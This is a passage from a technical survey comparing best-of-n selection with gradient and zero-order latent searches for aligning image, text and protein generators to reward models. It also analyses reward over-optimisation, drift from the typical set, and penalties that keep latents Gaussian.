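Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, trace the formula to earlier work on language models, including Stiennon and colleagues (2020) and Hilton and Gao (2022). They prove that when the same output can turn up twice, the formula gives only an upper bound on the divergence. With two equally likely outputs, for instance, the divergence can never exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats, but the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula overstates the divergence by at most 2n(n − 1)δ, where δ is the probability of the most likely output. Image generators almost never repeat an image, so the formula is accurate for them.

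In the Gaussian example from earlier, where the reward is one component of the latent, tilting is slightly cheaper than selection:

| n | Average reward of the best draw | KL of best-of-n, nats | KL of tilting to the same reward, nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.40 | 1.18 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.62 | 3.14 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 5.91 | 5.25 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 8.21 | 7.42 |

No distribution, including the one best-of-n produces, reaches a given average reward with a smaller divergence than tilting does. In the three-output example, best-of-10 returns A 35% of the time, B 56% and C just under 10%, for an average reward of 0.84 and a divergence of 0.90 nats. Tilting reaches the same average with a divergence of 0.56 nats. Best-of-n selection uses only the order of the rewards, so it would return C just as often if C's reward were 1.1 instead of 3. For the same reason, it doesn't require choosing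 an α and doesn't depend on the reward's units.

The table also shows that each tenfold increase in n adds less reward than the one before. Beirami and colleagues show that the best of n draws gets a higher reward than a single ordinary draw at most n/(n + 1) of the time, a limit that is already 80% at n = 4.

### Rare outputs

If a good output has probability p, best-of-n selection takes 1/p draws on average to find one, and about 3/p draws for a 95% chance of finding one. A 95% chance therefore takes about 30 draws if one output in ten is good, and about three million if one in a million is. Restricting the generator to its good outputs gives a distribution with a KL divergence of log(1/p) nats from the original, so the number of draws grows exponentially with the divergence.

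Following a gradient can avoid this growth in the number of draws. In the Gaussian example, a single draw exceeds a reward of 10 with probability 8 × 10⁻²⁴, so best-of-n selection would need about 10²³ draws. Gradient ascent gains 10 points of reward in 100 steps of length 0.1, because the gradient always points in the rewarded direction.

Zhai, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *MIRA*, make this argument for real image generators. They describe best-of-n as an unguided search that depends on a good image happening to be in the batch, and they expect gradient search to find rare images that selection would miss. The argument is sound if good outputs are rare and the gradient leads to them, but neither condition always holds.

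### Tests on the same generator

Shin and colleagues compared several methods on one-step SD-Turbo, using the LAION aesthetic score as the reward. They generated 16 images for each of 45 animal prompts.

| Method | Aesthetic score | Generator calls per image | Seconds per image | Cost relative to one plain image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain SD-Turbo | 6.09 | 1 | 0.06 | 1 |
| Best-of-32 | 6.57 | 32 | 2.51 | 44 |
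| ReNO | 6.52 | 13 | 2.42 | 43 |
| ZeNO | 6.50 | 482 | 30.78 | 543 |
| NPO | 6.46 | 1 | 0.15 | 2.6 |

Best-of-n selection had the highest score. ReNO made fewer than half as many generator calls but took about the same time, because each of its rounds also needs a backward pass. NPO, the trained latent sampler, scored almost as high with a small fraction of the compute per image, although the table doesn't include the compute used to train it.

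By a rough calculation, none of these scores is rare among random samples. The best of 32 Gaussian draws averages 2.07 standard deviations above the mean, so if scores for a prompt are roughly Gaussian, the gain of 0.48 from best-of-32 implies a standard deviation of about 0.23. Best-of-n selection would then need about 20 draws to match ReNO's average, 16 to match ZeNO's and 11 to match NPO's.

The test also put the guided searches at a disadvantage. ReNO ran for 13 rounds instead of its usual 50. ZeNO's 482 calls amount to about 30 rounds of 16 proposals, compared with the 200 rounds its creators used. Shin and colleagues had to write their own version of ZeNO because the official code was not public.

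They ran similar tests on text and proteins. For text, the reward was a language classifier's estimate of the probability that a passage was about science. Ordinary passages averaged 0.14, best-of-64 reached 0.96, NPO 0.94 and ZeNO only 0.54. Selection suits this task because passages about science are not especially rare. If one passage in ten scored highly, only about one batch of 64 in every 850 would contain no high-scoring passage.

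The protein reward, which favours β-sheets and a mixture of structures, was much harder to raise by selection. Best-of-256 increased it from −0.85 to −0.29, about a third of the way to NPO's 0.81. NPO's learned sampler found outputs that selection missed, although its proteins resembled one another more than the generator's usual ones. ZeNO reached only −0.73, so guidance alone does not guarantee success with rare outputs.

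### ZeNO against best-of-n

Kim and colleagues ran ZeNO for its full 200 rounds and gave best-of-n the same number of generator calls, 3,200 per image. Their control was a random walk through latent space that ignored the reward. DFGAN is a GAN that generates images of birds, LCM is a one-step generator distilled from SDXL, and HPSv3 is a newer model of human preferences.

| Generator and reward | Random walk | Best-of-n | ZeNO |
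|---|---|---|---|
| DMD2, PickScore | 20.49 | 22.29 | 22.68 |
| SDXL-Turbo, PickScore | 21.65 | 23.08 | 23.43 |
| LCM, PickScore | 18.53 | 20.65 | 21.53 |
| DFGAN, PickScore | 19.48 | 21.33 | 21.34 |
| SDXL-Turbo, HPSv3 | 9.80 | 13.69 | 14.19 |
| DMD2, GenEval counting | 0.16 | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| SDXL-Turbo, GenEval counting | 0.51 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| DMD2, GenEval positions | 0.09 | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| SDXL-Turbo, GenEval positions | 0.25 | 0.90 | 0.68 |

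ZeNO scored highest on both preference models, but selection accounted for most of the improvement over the random walk. One of the paper's aesthetic scores looks wrong. On SDXL-Turbo, best-of-n scored 4.65 and the random walk 5.43, but picking the highest-scoring of 3,200 independent samples should do at least as well as a walk that ignores the score.

GenEval has 80 counting prompts and 100 position prompts. On SDXL-Turbo, ZeNO solved 77 counting prompts and selection solved 74, a difference that could easily be chance. Selection solved 22 more position prompts than ZeNO, which is unlikely to be chance. Besides ZeNO's dependence on its starting latent, the kind of reward may contribute to this gap. If the detector rejects all 16 proposals equally, ZeNO's weights are all zero and the search has no direction. It then moves randomly around one layout, while independent draws continue to produce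 new ones.

Best-of-n selection failed on 16 of the 100 position prompts with DMD2. For a typical one of these 16, the chance that a single draw succeeds is probably below one in a thousand. Guidance should help most when successful outputs are this rare, yet ZeNO failed on more of the position prompts than selection did.

Equal numbers of generator calls need not take equal time, so Kim and colleagues also compared PickScores after equal running times on one RTX 4090 graphics card, again with SDXL-Turbo:

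| Seconds | Best-of-n | ZeNO |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (first scores) | 22.81 | 22.50 |
| 100 | 23.08 | 23.15 |
| 200 | 23.20 | 23.38 |
| 300 | 23.20 | 23.52 |

Best-of-n starts ahead because it can pick the best image from its first batch, while ZeNO starts from a single latent. ZeNO overtakes it within 100 seconds and keeps improving. This fits the results on SD-Turbo, where a short ZeNO run did worse than best-of-n. The final gap of 0.32 is modest. If these scores are on the Bradley–Terry scale used to train PickScore, people would prefer ZeNO's image about 58% of the time, assuming the search has not exploited PickScore's errors.

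### Parallel draws and sequential updates

The comparison used one graphics card, and more hardware would favour best-of-n selection. Its draws are independent, so 3,200 processors could generate and score all the candidates in the time needed for one. ZeNO can evaluate the 16 proposals of a round in parallel, but each round must wait for the previous one to finish, so 200 rounds take at least as long as 200 generations, however many processors it has. ReNO's 50 gradient steps must also run in sequence.

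Selection also needs less memory than a gradient search because it has no backward pass. In tests by Zhai and colleagues, best-of-50 used at most 2.6 GB and their gradient method used 9.0 GB. If a user changes the reward, selection only has to rescore the stored images, while a guided search has to start over.

### Local search and random search

Ma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps*, treated the choice of starting noise as a way to spend extra computation, since adding more denoising steps soon stops helping. They compared best-of-n, which they call random search, with two local methods:

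- Zero-order search generates images from a few latents at a fixed distance from the current one, moves to the best and repeats.
- Search over paths works during sampling. It adds fresh noise to partly denoised images, denoises them a little further than before, and keeps the most promising.

They tested all three on FLUX.1-dev, a large text-to-image model, with 200 varied prompts and enough computation for 96 images per prompt. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a multimodal model from Google, graded the chosen images from 0 to 100 for qualities such as accuracy and consistency. The search didn't use these grades. FLUX.1-dev scored 84.3 without search.

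| Reward used in the search | Random search | Zero-order search | Search over paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic score | 86.0 | 85.9 | 85.9 |
| CLIP score | 86.2 | 85.5 | 85.5 |
| ImageReward | 87.1 | 86.2 | 86.3 |
| Average rank on all three | 88.2 | 87.3 | 86.8 |

Random search had the highest grade in every row. It also did best on each individual reward when that reward was the target, reaching an ImageReward of 1.58, compared with 1.50 and 1.49 for the local methods. Ma and colleagues' explanation is that the local methods use their budget to improve mediocre candidates, while random search draws new ones. However, their zero-order search tried only two neighbours at a time, which is weak guidance. On ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, they also tried following the true gradient and found no significant advantage over zero-order search, even though it takes more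 computation.

When ImageNet images were selected by classifier score, random search made them less varied, because the classifier scores each image separately and the same kind keeps scoring highest. The local methods had the advantage of preserving more variety, because each search stayed near its own starting point.

Selection can also make up for a smaller generator. With selection, PixArt-Σ matched FLUX.1-dev's CLIP score and ImageReward and received a higher grade, 85.6, using about 9% of the computation that FLUX.1-dev needs for one image. The comparison favours PixArt-Σ somewhat, because its images were selected partly by CLIP score and ImageReward.

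### Stopping weak candidates early

Ordinary best-of-n finishes every candidate, including those that look hopeless halfway through. Progressive Seed Pruning, which Guimarães and Perona (2026), in *Inference-Time Scaling of Diffusion Models via Progressive Seed Pruning*, introduced in July 2026, spends the same number of denoising steps on twice as many latents. With a budget of four full images, it works as follows:

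1. Start denoising eight latents.
2. After 25% of the steps, score the estimated clean image for each and keep the best four.
3. After 50% of the steps, score them again and keep the best two.
4. Finish those two and return the one with the higher reward.

The three stages use as many steps as generating 4 complete images (8 × 0.25 + 4 × 0.25 + 2 × 0.5 = 4). Pruning can work with less accurate early estimates than gradient guidance needs, because the estimates only have to rank the candidates well enough to keep a good one.

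Guimarães and Perona used ImageReward to choose the images and evaluated them with GenEval's object detector. They also asked people whether each image matched its prompt. Three raters judged each of 553 images per method, and Guimarães and Perona used the majority answer.

| Generator | Measure | One plain image | Best-of-4 | Pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | GenEval | 0.434 | 0.542 | 0.574 |
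| | Human raters | 0.431 | 0.594 | 0.624 |
| SDXL | GenEval | 0.529 | 0.629 | 0.645 |
| | Human raters | 0.531 | 0.682 | 0.713 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | GenEval | 0.713 | 0.747 | 0.747 |
| | Human raters | 0.787 | 0.831 | 0.841 |

Best-of-4 accounts for most of the gain. In the human ratings, pruning adds one to three percentage points. With 553 images per method, a three-point difference could be chance, but pruning came out ahead on all three generators. On the two older generators, best-of-4 scored 15 or 16 points higher than a single plain image, a difference far too large to be chance.

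Pruning takes slightly longer than best-of-4 because it has to decode and score unfinished images. On an H200, a data-centre graphics card, an SDXL image took 13.7 seconds with pruning, 12.5 with best-of-4 and 23.9 with best-of-8. The larger starting batch also raised peak memory from 8.3 to 13.3 GB. Pruning sometimes discards the candidate that would have been best, but this loss shrinks as the budget grows. Guimarães and Perona expect smaller gains for qualities such as visual appeal, which depend on details that appear late in generation, than for the number and arrangement of objects, which are visible much earlier.

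### When guidance finds what selection misses

The clearest evidence for guidance comes from rewards that favour images the generator rarely produces. Zhai and colleagues tested Stable Diffusion 1.5 on 45 animal prompts with several rewards, including image brightness and darkness. DNO, the gradient search described earlier, optimises the noise at every step. MIRA is similar but adds a penalty meant to keep the images close to those the generator usually produces.

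| Method | Aesthetic score | HPSv2 | Brightness | Darkness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain generator | 5.37 | 0.278 | −0.123 | 0.087 |
| Best-of-50 | 6.11 | 0.321 | 0.105 | 0.353 |
| MIRA | 5.65 | 0.285 | 0.805 | 0.894 |
| DNO | 9.04 | 0.287 | 0.945 | 1.044 |

Best-of-n selection cannot practically match MIRA on darkness. The results for 30, 40 and 50 draws all fit a Gaussian with a standard deviation of about 0.12, which would put MIRA's average nearly seven standard deviations above the mean. Selection would need hundreds of billions of draws to find one image that scores that high. Extrapolating this far is unreliable, but the number would be impractical even if the estimate were off by a large factor.

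The same calculation gives the opposite result for the aesthetic score. MIRA's average of 5.65 is about what best-of-3 would produce. On HPSv2, best-of-50 beat both gradient methods. DNO's aesthetic score of 9.04 is far higher than selection could produce, but its images matched their prompts less well, with a CLIP score of 23.0 against 24.1 for best-of-50.

Zhai and colleagues also gave MIRA and best-of-50 equal running time and used GPT-4o, an OpenAI multimodal model, to choose between their images. MIRA won 82% of comparisons on brightness, 80% on darkness and 53% on the aesthetic score. With 45 prompts, 53% is 24 wins to 21, effectively a tie.

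Guidance does find rare outputs, but many of the rewards in these tests don't require them. When a few dozen draws usually include a good one, selection is hard to outperform and much simpler. Guidance has the advantage when the target lies many standard deviations above the average and the reward rises with each small improvement. A brightness reward works this way because a slightly lighter image scores slightly higher. Selection did better when the reward came from a detector that only accepts or rejects a layout, with no partial score for small improvements, even on prompts that selection rarely solved.

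The two approaches can also be combined. Selection gains most from its first few draws, while guidance improves more slowly but for longer, so a search could start from the best of several random latents. CARINOX instead runs five gradient searches and selects the best result.

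## How an unconstrained search exploits the reward

The gradient search DNO had by far the highest aesthetic score in the last comparison, but the judges in two tests preferred other images. Zhai and colleagues had GPT-4o choose between DNO's images and the generator's plain ones for the same 45 prompts. DNO won only 19 of the 45 comparisons, while best-of-50 won 25. The test put DNO at some disadvantage, because GPT-4o was told to mark down oversaturated and oversharpened images, and DNO's tend to be oversaturated. But 100 volunteers who had no such instructions were harsher, preferring images from MIRA, the constrained search with much lower aesthetic scores, in 80% of comparisons with DNO.

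### Loopholes and drift

Tang and colleagues distinguish two ways in which a search can raise the reward without improving the output. In the first, the search finds outputs that look much like the generator's ordinary ones but score too high. In the second, the search leaves the range of outputs that the generator ordinarily produces. They call the second out-of-distribution reward hacking and consider it a common problem in DNO.

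Loopholes often come from what the reward leaves out. The LAION aesthetic predictor ignores the prompt, so a beautiful picture of the wrong subject can get a high score. GenEval's detector checks only the requested objects. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026), a paper on fine-tuning, shows that training on GenEval alone often produces images with simplified compositions and no background. A latent search that uses the detector as its reward, as ZeNO did in one test, could exploit the same loophole. Reward models for text have loopholes too. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), a paper on best-of-n selection for language models, mentions their preference for certain formatting, which doesn't necessarily make an answer more correct.

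A gradient search can both exploit loopholes in the reward and drift in this sense. Best-of-n selection can also exploit loopholes, but it can't drift, because every candidate is an ordinary sample from the generator.

### How a latent leaves the typical set

The starting noise of Stable Diffusion 1.5 has 16,384 numbers. Gaussian draws with that many numbers have lengths close to 128, and practically all fall between 125 and 131. This narrow shell contains the typical set.

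High density is a poor guide to whether the generator can handle a latent, as the all-zero latent shows. The Gaussian density is highest at z = 0, where it is e⁸¹⁹² times the density at a typical draw. Yet a draw almost never lands near zero, because thousands of numbers would all have to be small at once. The chance that a draw has half the usual length or less is below 10⁻²²⁶³. When Tang and colleagues gave Stable Diffusion 1.5 the all-zero latent with the prompt "black duck", the image showed nothing recognisable.

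The cause lies in how the network learned. During training, its inputs at the highest noise levels were almost pure Gaussian noise, and its task was to estimate that noise. An all-zero input contains no noise, so training never determined what the network should return. The sampler then computes a clean image from the estimate:

x̂_0 = (x_t − √(1 − ᾱ_t) ε̂) / √ᾱ_t.

When ᾱ_t is 0.01, this formula multiplies any error in ε̂ by about ten. The next step starts from the faulty result, so its input is probably abnormal as well.

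A search that follows the reward's gradient drifts because its steps keep pushing the latent in related directions, rarely toward zero. The latent can become extremely improbable while its length hardly changes. In the Gaussian example, where the reward is one component of the latent, moving a typical latent of 65,536 numbers by 10 along the rewarded direction increases its length only from 256.0 to 256.2, even though ordinary draws practically never have a component that large.

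Tang and colleagues tested a latent of normal length by drawing a quarter of its numbers at random and copying them into the other three quarters. Each quarter was a valid Gaussian sample, but ordinary latents don't contain this repetition, and the image was again poor. Hwang, Kim and Sung (2025) demonstrate the same problem with FLUX and the prompt "A car" in *Moment- and Power-Spectrum-Based Gaussianity Regularization for Text-to-Image Models*. Even when a latent's numbers had the right spread of values, regular patterns in their arrangement visibly damaged the image.

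The reward becomes less reliable once the outputs are abnormal. Zhai and colleagues point out that reward models learn to judge the kinds of images that generators normally make. On unfamiliar images, a reward model's errors can be large in either direction. A search that maximises the score favours images that the model overrates, so it exploits flaws in the reward even if it isn't designed to find them.

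### The ring, the duck and the fly

Tang and colleagues first demonstrated drift on a generator small enough to plot. They trained a diffusion model on points spread evenly over a ring with an inner radius of 0.8 and an outer radius of 1.2. The reward was highest at the point (1.4, 1.4), which lies outside the ring:

r(x) = −(x₁ − 1.4)² − (x₂ − 1.4)².

The best point on the ring scores −0.61, so a search can score higher only by leaving the ring. Every sample started on the ring, but none were still there after 1,000 gradient steps.

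A perfect network would have prevented the worst of this, because its estimate of the clean point is an average of points on the ring, which can't lie outside radius 1.2. A search can therefore pass that radius only by exploiting the network's errors. A frozen generator does restrict the search to its own range, as argued earlier, but a real network's range over all possible latents includes more than its ordinary outputs.

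The second demonstration used Stable Diffusion 1.5, the prompt "black duck" and a reward equal to the average brightness of the pixels. The duck looked bluish after about 20 steps and was white after 50. Tang and colleagues also measured how plausible the latent was as a Gaussian draw, based on the averages and correlations of its numbers. This plausibility approached zero at about step 20, as the duck was losing its colour. In a larger test with 1,000 random seeds and prompts such as "black rabbit", images matched their prompts less well when the search did nothing to keep the noise typical of a Gaussian draw.

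The duck is good evidence that the generator stopped following its prompt, but it doesn't show a reward model making a mistake, because the image was in fact brighter. Someone who asks for a black duck just doesn't want a brighter image. Tang and colleagues deliberately chose a reward that conflicts with the prompt because the conflict makes drift easy to trigger and see.

Zhai and colleagues prompted Stable Diffusion 1.5 to "generate an image of a fly" and used DNO to raise the image's aesthetic score, a learned reward. The score rose, but the image no longer contained a fly. They ran DNO with its usual penalty on improbable noise, so even a partly constrained search can fail this way.

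They attribute the missing fly to drift. A loophole is probably also involved, since the aesthetic predictor scores the image without using the prompt. Zhai and colleagues found separate evidence of drift across the whole set of animal prompts. They compared optimised images with 900 ordinary ones using a distance called CMMD, which was 0.281 for DNO and 0.063 for MIRA. When the reward was darkness, DNO produced almost completely black images, and in one case the white cat in the prompt had disappeared.

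### When other scores fall

A held-out score can reveal over-optimisation without a human judge. Hwang and colleagues optimised the aesthetic score on a one-step version of FLUX for 500 rounds, using animal prompts, and measured two held-out scores, HPSv2 and ImageReward, every 100 rounds. Without any constraint on the latent, both fell steadily as the aesthetic score rose. The images also developed cartoon-like artefacts.

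The fall in the held-out scores is stronger evidence than a rise would have been. The aesthetic predictor and HPSv2 both build on CLIP, so a flaw they share could raise both scores without improving the images. A shared flaw can't easily explain why one score falls as the other rises. However, HPSv2 and ImageReward scores depend on both the quality of an image and its match to the prompt, so the curves alone don't show which got worse.

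Tang and colleagues also saw HPSv2 and PickScore fall when they optimised the aesthetic score without a constraint. But their plausibility measure fell much more slowly than when they optimised brightness, and they suggest that the aesthetic predictor gives abnormal images low scores. Those low scores would keep the image looking normal but wouldn't keep the requested subject in it.

The outcome also depends on how much of the noise the search controls. With PickScore as the reward, Hwang and colleagues' unconstrained search soon levelled off. *Spectral Evolution Search* (Ye, Duan and colleagues, 2026) reports a worse result for DNO with the same reward on SDXL. Over 30 steps, the average PickScore of its four example images rose from 22.7 to 26.0. If the scores were on PickScore's training scale and still reliable, people would prefer the new images about 97% of the time. But Ye and colleagues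 describe unnatural noise in the textures and severe damage to the images, even though DNO was again using its penalty. Four examples chosen to show a rival method's weakness are limited evidence, but the gap between predicted and actual quality is very large.

They regard such images as adversarial examples, inputs that get a high score because of details that mean little to people. They say reward models are overly sensitive to fine, high-frequency detail, and that the gradient steers the search toward it. This seems to conflict with their paper's main finding that, when they added small disturbances to SDXL's starting noise, fine-grained ones affected the image much less than coarse ones. That finding suggests the generator should filter out most of the misleading detail that a search would add.

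The two findings are compatible if the damage comes from noise added late in sampling. DNO adjusts the noise that the sampler adds at each step as well as the starting noise, and fewer steps remain to smooth out noise added near the end. That might explain why DNO produced artefacts so quickly while the search on one-step FLUX, which controls only the starting noise, levelled off. None of these papers tested this explanation directly, and the two experiments also used different generators.

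### Quality against optimisation pressure

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) showed the general pattern in language models. They used one reward model as a stand-in for human judgement and trained weaker proxies to imitate it. As they optimised outputs harder against a proxy, the proxy's score kept rising, but the stand-in's score rose at first and then fell.

The winner's curse is part of the explanation. In an auction, the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value. Similarly, the highest-scoring output has usually benefited from an error in its score. Suppose each score is the sum of the true quality and an independent error, both drawn from a standard Gaussian. The best of 100 outputs then has an average score of 3.55, but only half of that is quality. The score overstates the improvement in this example, but true quality still rises with the number of outputs. For quality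 to fall, the outputs with the very highest scores must be worse than those with high scores.

Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, analyse this case for best-of-n selection. With u again standing for an output's rank among ordinary outputs, and nu^(n−1) for the density of the best of n draws, the average true quality is

Q(n) = ∫₀¹ q(u) n u^(n−1) du,

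where q(u) is the average quality of outputs at rank u. They call the point after which Q falls while the proxy keeps rising the hacking threshold.

For example, if q(u) = u − u¹⁰⁰, quality rises with the score over about 95% of outputs, then drops sharply to zero at the top score. The integral gives Q(n) = n/(n + 1) − n/(n + 100).

| n | Average rank by proxy score | Average true quality | KL from the generator, nats |
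|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.82 | 1.40 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 3.62 |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | 0.09 | 5.91 |

The hacking threshold is n = 10. By n = 100, the true quality has fallen back to its starting level, but the proxy score does not reflect the decline. Testing the reward on ordinary samples might also miss the problem, because only about one in twenty comes from the region where the reward is misleading.

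In best-of-n, average quality can't change direction more often as n grows than quality does as the score rises. If quality rises with the score up to some rank and falls after it, average quality has at most one peak. Khalaf and colleagues state a theorem that is too general. It says that for any bounded, non-negative measure of quality, the average must rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise as n grows. Suppose that outputs have quality 1 if their rank is between 0.80 and 0.95 or above 0.9999, and quality 0 otherwise. Average quality is then 0.15 at n = 1, 0.50 at n = 8, 0.02 at n = 100 and almost 1 at n = 100,000, so it changes direction twice.

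*From Curiosity to Caution* shows that the accuracy of ordinary best-of-n selection first rose and then fell as the number of candidates, n, grew. The test used GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems on which accuracy is easy to check. The candidates all came from the unmodified model, so drift in the model can't explain the decline.

The divergence of best-of-n selection grows only with the logarithm of n, so selection may need too much compute to reach the point of best quality. Gradient ascent isn't limited in this way and can pass that point within an ordinary run. Khalaf and colleagues' analysis doesn't cover gradient search, whose outputs may come from outside the generator's ordinary range. For such outputs, a rank among ordinary samples is weak evidence of quality.

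### One target for every prompt

Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, propose two causes of over-optimisation in image generation. The first is that common methods, among which they include ReNO, use the same target for every prompt. They write the loss for an image x as

L(x) = C − Σ w_k R_k(x),

where the R_k are the rewards, the w_k are their weights and C is a constant that serves as an upper bound on the total. But an acceptable picture of one subject may reach a much higher score than an acceptable picture of another. Ba and colleagues illustrate this with 50 images for each of 20 prompts, whose scores covered clearly different ranges. If C is above the highest total that any acceptable image for a prompt can reach, the loss continues to push the score up after that point. Only unacceptable images can then satisfy it.

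The observation about different ceilings is useful, but C can't be the cause. C is a constant, so it disappears from the gradient, and the optimisation would proceed identically with any other value. The problem is that the loss has no stopping point. A loss such as (C − R)² would have one at R = C, so the choice of C would then matter.

Ba and colleagues also tested that idea, using a baseline that gave each reward a separate target for each prompt and penalised the squared distance from it. Of its images, 10.8% beat the original generator's on all four rewards and 6.7% were worse on all four. An equally weighted sum of the rewards, with no prompt-specific targets, did better on both measures, at 12.7% and 3.2%. Their complete method reached 17.1% and 2.4%, but it also removes unreliable rewards during training and matches groups of images to groups of targets. Prompt-specific targets alone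 therefore don't account for its success.

The second proposed cause is weak reward models. In Ba and colleagues' tests, CLIP score predicted human choices 60% of the time and HPS 73%, while two of their own models, ICT and HP, reached about 88%. They assume that less accurate models offer more shortcuts, and their training run fits this. Images became oversaturated and striped by step 200, which they traced to HPS. After they removed it, textures became pixelated at step 600, which they traced to CLIP. Training with ICT and HP then remained stable. But they also collected examples of ICT and HP failing, so high accuracy on ordinary images reduces the risk without eliminating it.

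Another run used CLIP score as the only reward. After 100 steps, no score had changed noticeably. After 400 steps, CLIP score was up 7.3%, but HPS was down 2.8% and HP was down 4.4%.

All these experiments changed the generator's weights, so they are indirect evidence about latent search. The point about different ceilings applies to latent search more easily. ReNO runs 50 rounds for every prompt, which will be too many for some prompts and too few for others if their ceilings differ.

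### What freezing the weights protects

Freezing the generator's weights limits lasting damage. If a search ruins one image, the user can go back to an earlier round, and an ordinary latent still produces an ordinary image. When fine-tuning over-optimises a reward, the damage stays in the model's weights. A trained latent sampler falls between the two. It leaves the generator intact, but any loophole it has learned to exploit will affect every output until someone retrains or removes it.

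Freezing the weights gives individual outputs much less protection. The fly, the black images and the damaged textures all came from generators with frozen weights. A search for one image only has to satisfy the reward once, so it can exploit a flaw that would be useless for every other prompt. ReNO keeps the highest-scoring image from the search, but this offers no protection once a higher reward stops indicating better quality, because that image may be the most over-optimised.

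The generator still restricts what a search can produce, probably most strongly when the latent is small and the search is short. In ReNO's test, most images improved on a reward that the search had not used. The experiments with clear damage used more rounds, more of the noise, or a reward that ignored the prompt.

Keeping latents typical helps limit drift, but it doesn't stop the search from exploiting flaws in the reward. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* reports a similar result for fine-tuning. A KL penalty slowed the rise in reward, but models trained with and without the penalty exploited the reward in similar ways when compared at similar reward levels.

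## Constraints on the search and what they guarantee

The mildest remedies for over-optimisation limit how far or how fast the search can go, for example by ending it early. Stronger ones are meant to keep the latents typical of Gaussian draws. The most ambitious is meant to keep the outputs typical of the generator by penalising changes in the images.

### Few rounds, short steps and several rewards

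ReNO constrains its search by stopping after 50 rounds, clipping gradients and summing four rewards. To illustrate the value of stopping early, Eyring and colleagues used a reward for making an image as red or as blue as possible. The search first recoloured the car and then started on the background. The result was satisfactory after ten rounds, although a solid block of colour would earn the highest reward. A limit on rounds works when the useful changes come before the harmful ones, but it doesn't help determine when to stop.

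Clipping the gradient limits how far the latent can move in each round. ReNO multiplies each gradient by 5 for most generators, so a gradient clipped to length 0.1 moves the latent by 0.5. Each step also adds nine-tenths of the previous step. If the gradients keep pointing the same way, the steps grow to almost 5, and 50 rounds can cover a distance of about 200. SD-Turbo's latents have a typical length of 128, and two unrelated ones are about 181 apart, so clipping doesn't guarantee that the search stays near its starting point. In practice, Eyring and colleagues found that the final image still shared significant details with the first one.

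Optimising a weighted sum of rewards guards against a flaw that raises one reward if the flaw lowers the rest of the sum by more. It doesn't guard against a flaw that the rewards share. ReNO weights ImageReward so heavily that a flaw that raised it by three points would increase the total even if the other three rewards fell from the top of their usual ranges to the bottom. The choice of rewards is also a safeguard. Eyring and colleagues tried optimising the LAION aesthetic predictor as well and found that higher-scoring images did not always look better.

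### A penalty on length

ReNO's fourth limit is a penalty on latents of unusual length. Penalising ‖z‖² alone would pull every latent towards zero, where generators fail. ReNO instead uses the probability density of the length itself. For a Gaussian vector of d numbers, the density of the length r is proportional to r^(d−1) exp(−r²/2). The exponential is the Gaussian density at that distance from zero, and r^(d−1) accounts for the growing surface of the sphere. The search adds a small multiple of the logarithm to the reward:

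K(z) = (d − 1) log‖z‖ − ‖z‖²/2.

K is highest when the latent's length is √(d − 1), which is almost exactly 128 for d = 16,384. It rules out the all-zero latent, where it falls to minus infinity. Near the peak, K drops by about (‖z‖ − 128)². ReNO multiplies K by 0.01, which makes the penalty fairly weak. A latent of length 138 is 14 standard deviations too long but loses only about one point from a total reward that usually varies by 6.5.

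A larger weight would not fix the main gap. The gradient of K is

∇K = ((d − 1)/‖z‖² − 1) z,

which always points along z or directly against it. The penalty can stretch or shrink a latent, but it has no effect on the latent's direction. In the earlier Gaussian example, the reward is u·z, the component of z along a fixed direction u. The latent 128u has a perfectly ordinary length, so it passes. Its reward is 128, but the component of an ordinary draw along u has a standard deviation of 1. The chance of drawing a component that large is about 10⁻³⁵⁶⁰.

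ReNO's search may change the latents in ways that the penalty does not capture. On SD-Turbo, the search made images for the same prompt more varied, lowering their average similarity from 0.770 to 0.712. Eyring and colleagues suspect this is because the search adds structure to the noise. If so, the optimised latents differ systematically from Gaussian draws even when their lengths are typical.

### Means and covariances

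DNO's penalty also tests whether the numbers in a latent have the right average and vary independently. It shuffles the latent, cuts it into m blocks z₁, …, z_m of k numbers each, and computes two quantities:

M₁ = ‖(1/m) Σ z_i‖
M₂ = ‖(1/m) Σ z_i z_iᵀ − I‖.

M₁ is the length of the average block, which should be close to zero. M₂ measures how far the covariance of the blocks is from the identity matrix I, the covariance of independent numbers with variance 1. Two standard inequalities limit the probability that a Gaussian draw would give values at least this large:

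p₁ = min(1, 2 exp(−mM₁²/(2k)))
p₂ = min(1, 2 exp(−(m/2) max(0, √(1 + M₂) − 1 − √(k/m))²)).

(The paper prints "max" in place of each "min", which must be a slip, since the limits would then never be below 1.) The search maximises

r(f(z)) + γ E[log p₁ + log p₂],

where γ sets the strength of the penalty and the average is over random shuffles, 100 of them in each round.

Tang and colleagues tested the penalty on rewards that contradict the prompt. They asked Stable Diffusion 1.5 for black animals while rewarding brightness, and for white animals while rewarding darkness. The penalty slowed the search slightly, but the images matched their prompts much better throughout, according to CLIP score and a second measure of image-text match. Between images with almost the same reward, those found with the penalty were more likely to show an animal of the requested colour. This comparison is good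 evidence because it separates the effect of the penalty from the effect of optimising less. The search could still reach unusual images, such as animals on purely black or white backgrounds, which the generator does not produce from a prompt alone.

The penalty made less difference with learned rewards. Because these rewards cause less drift, Tang and colleagues reduced γ from 1 to 0.1 for them. When the search optimised the aesthetic score, the penalty stopped HPSv2 and PickScore from falling and did not significantly affect speed. But even with this penalty, DNO lost the fly and damaged the textures in the earlier examples.

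The block size also matters. In the darkness test, blocks of 2 or 10 numbers worked better than single numbers or blocks of 100. Single numbers have no covariance to test, and there are too few large blocks for the inequalities to be accurate.

### Moments and frequencies

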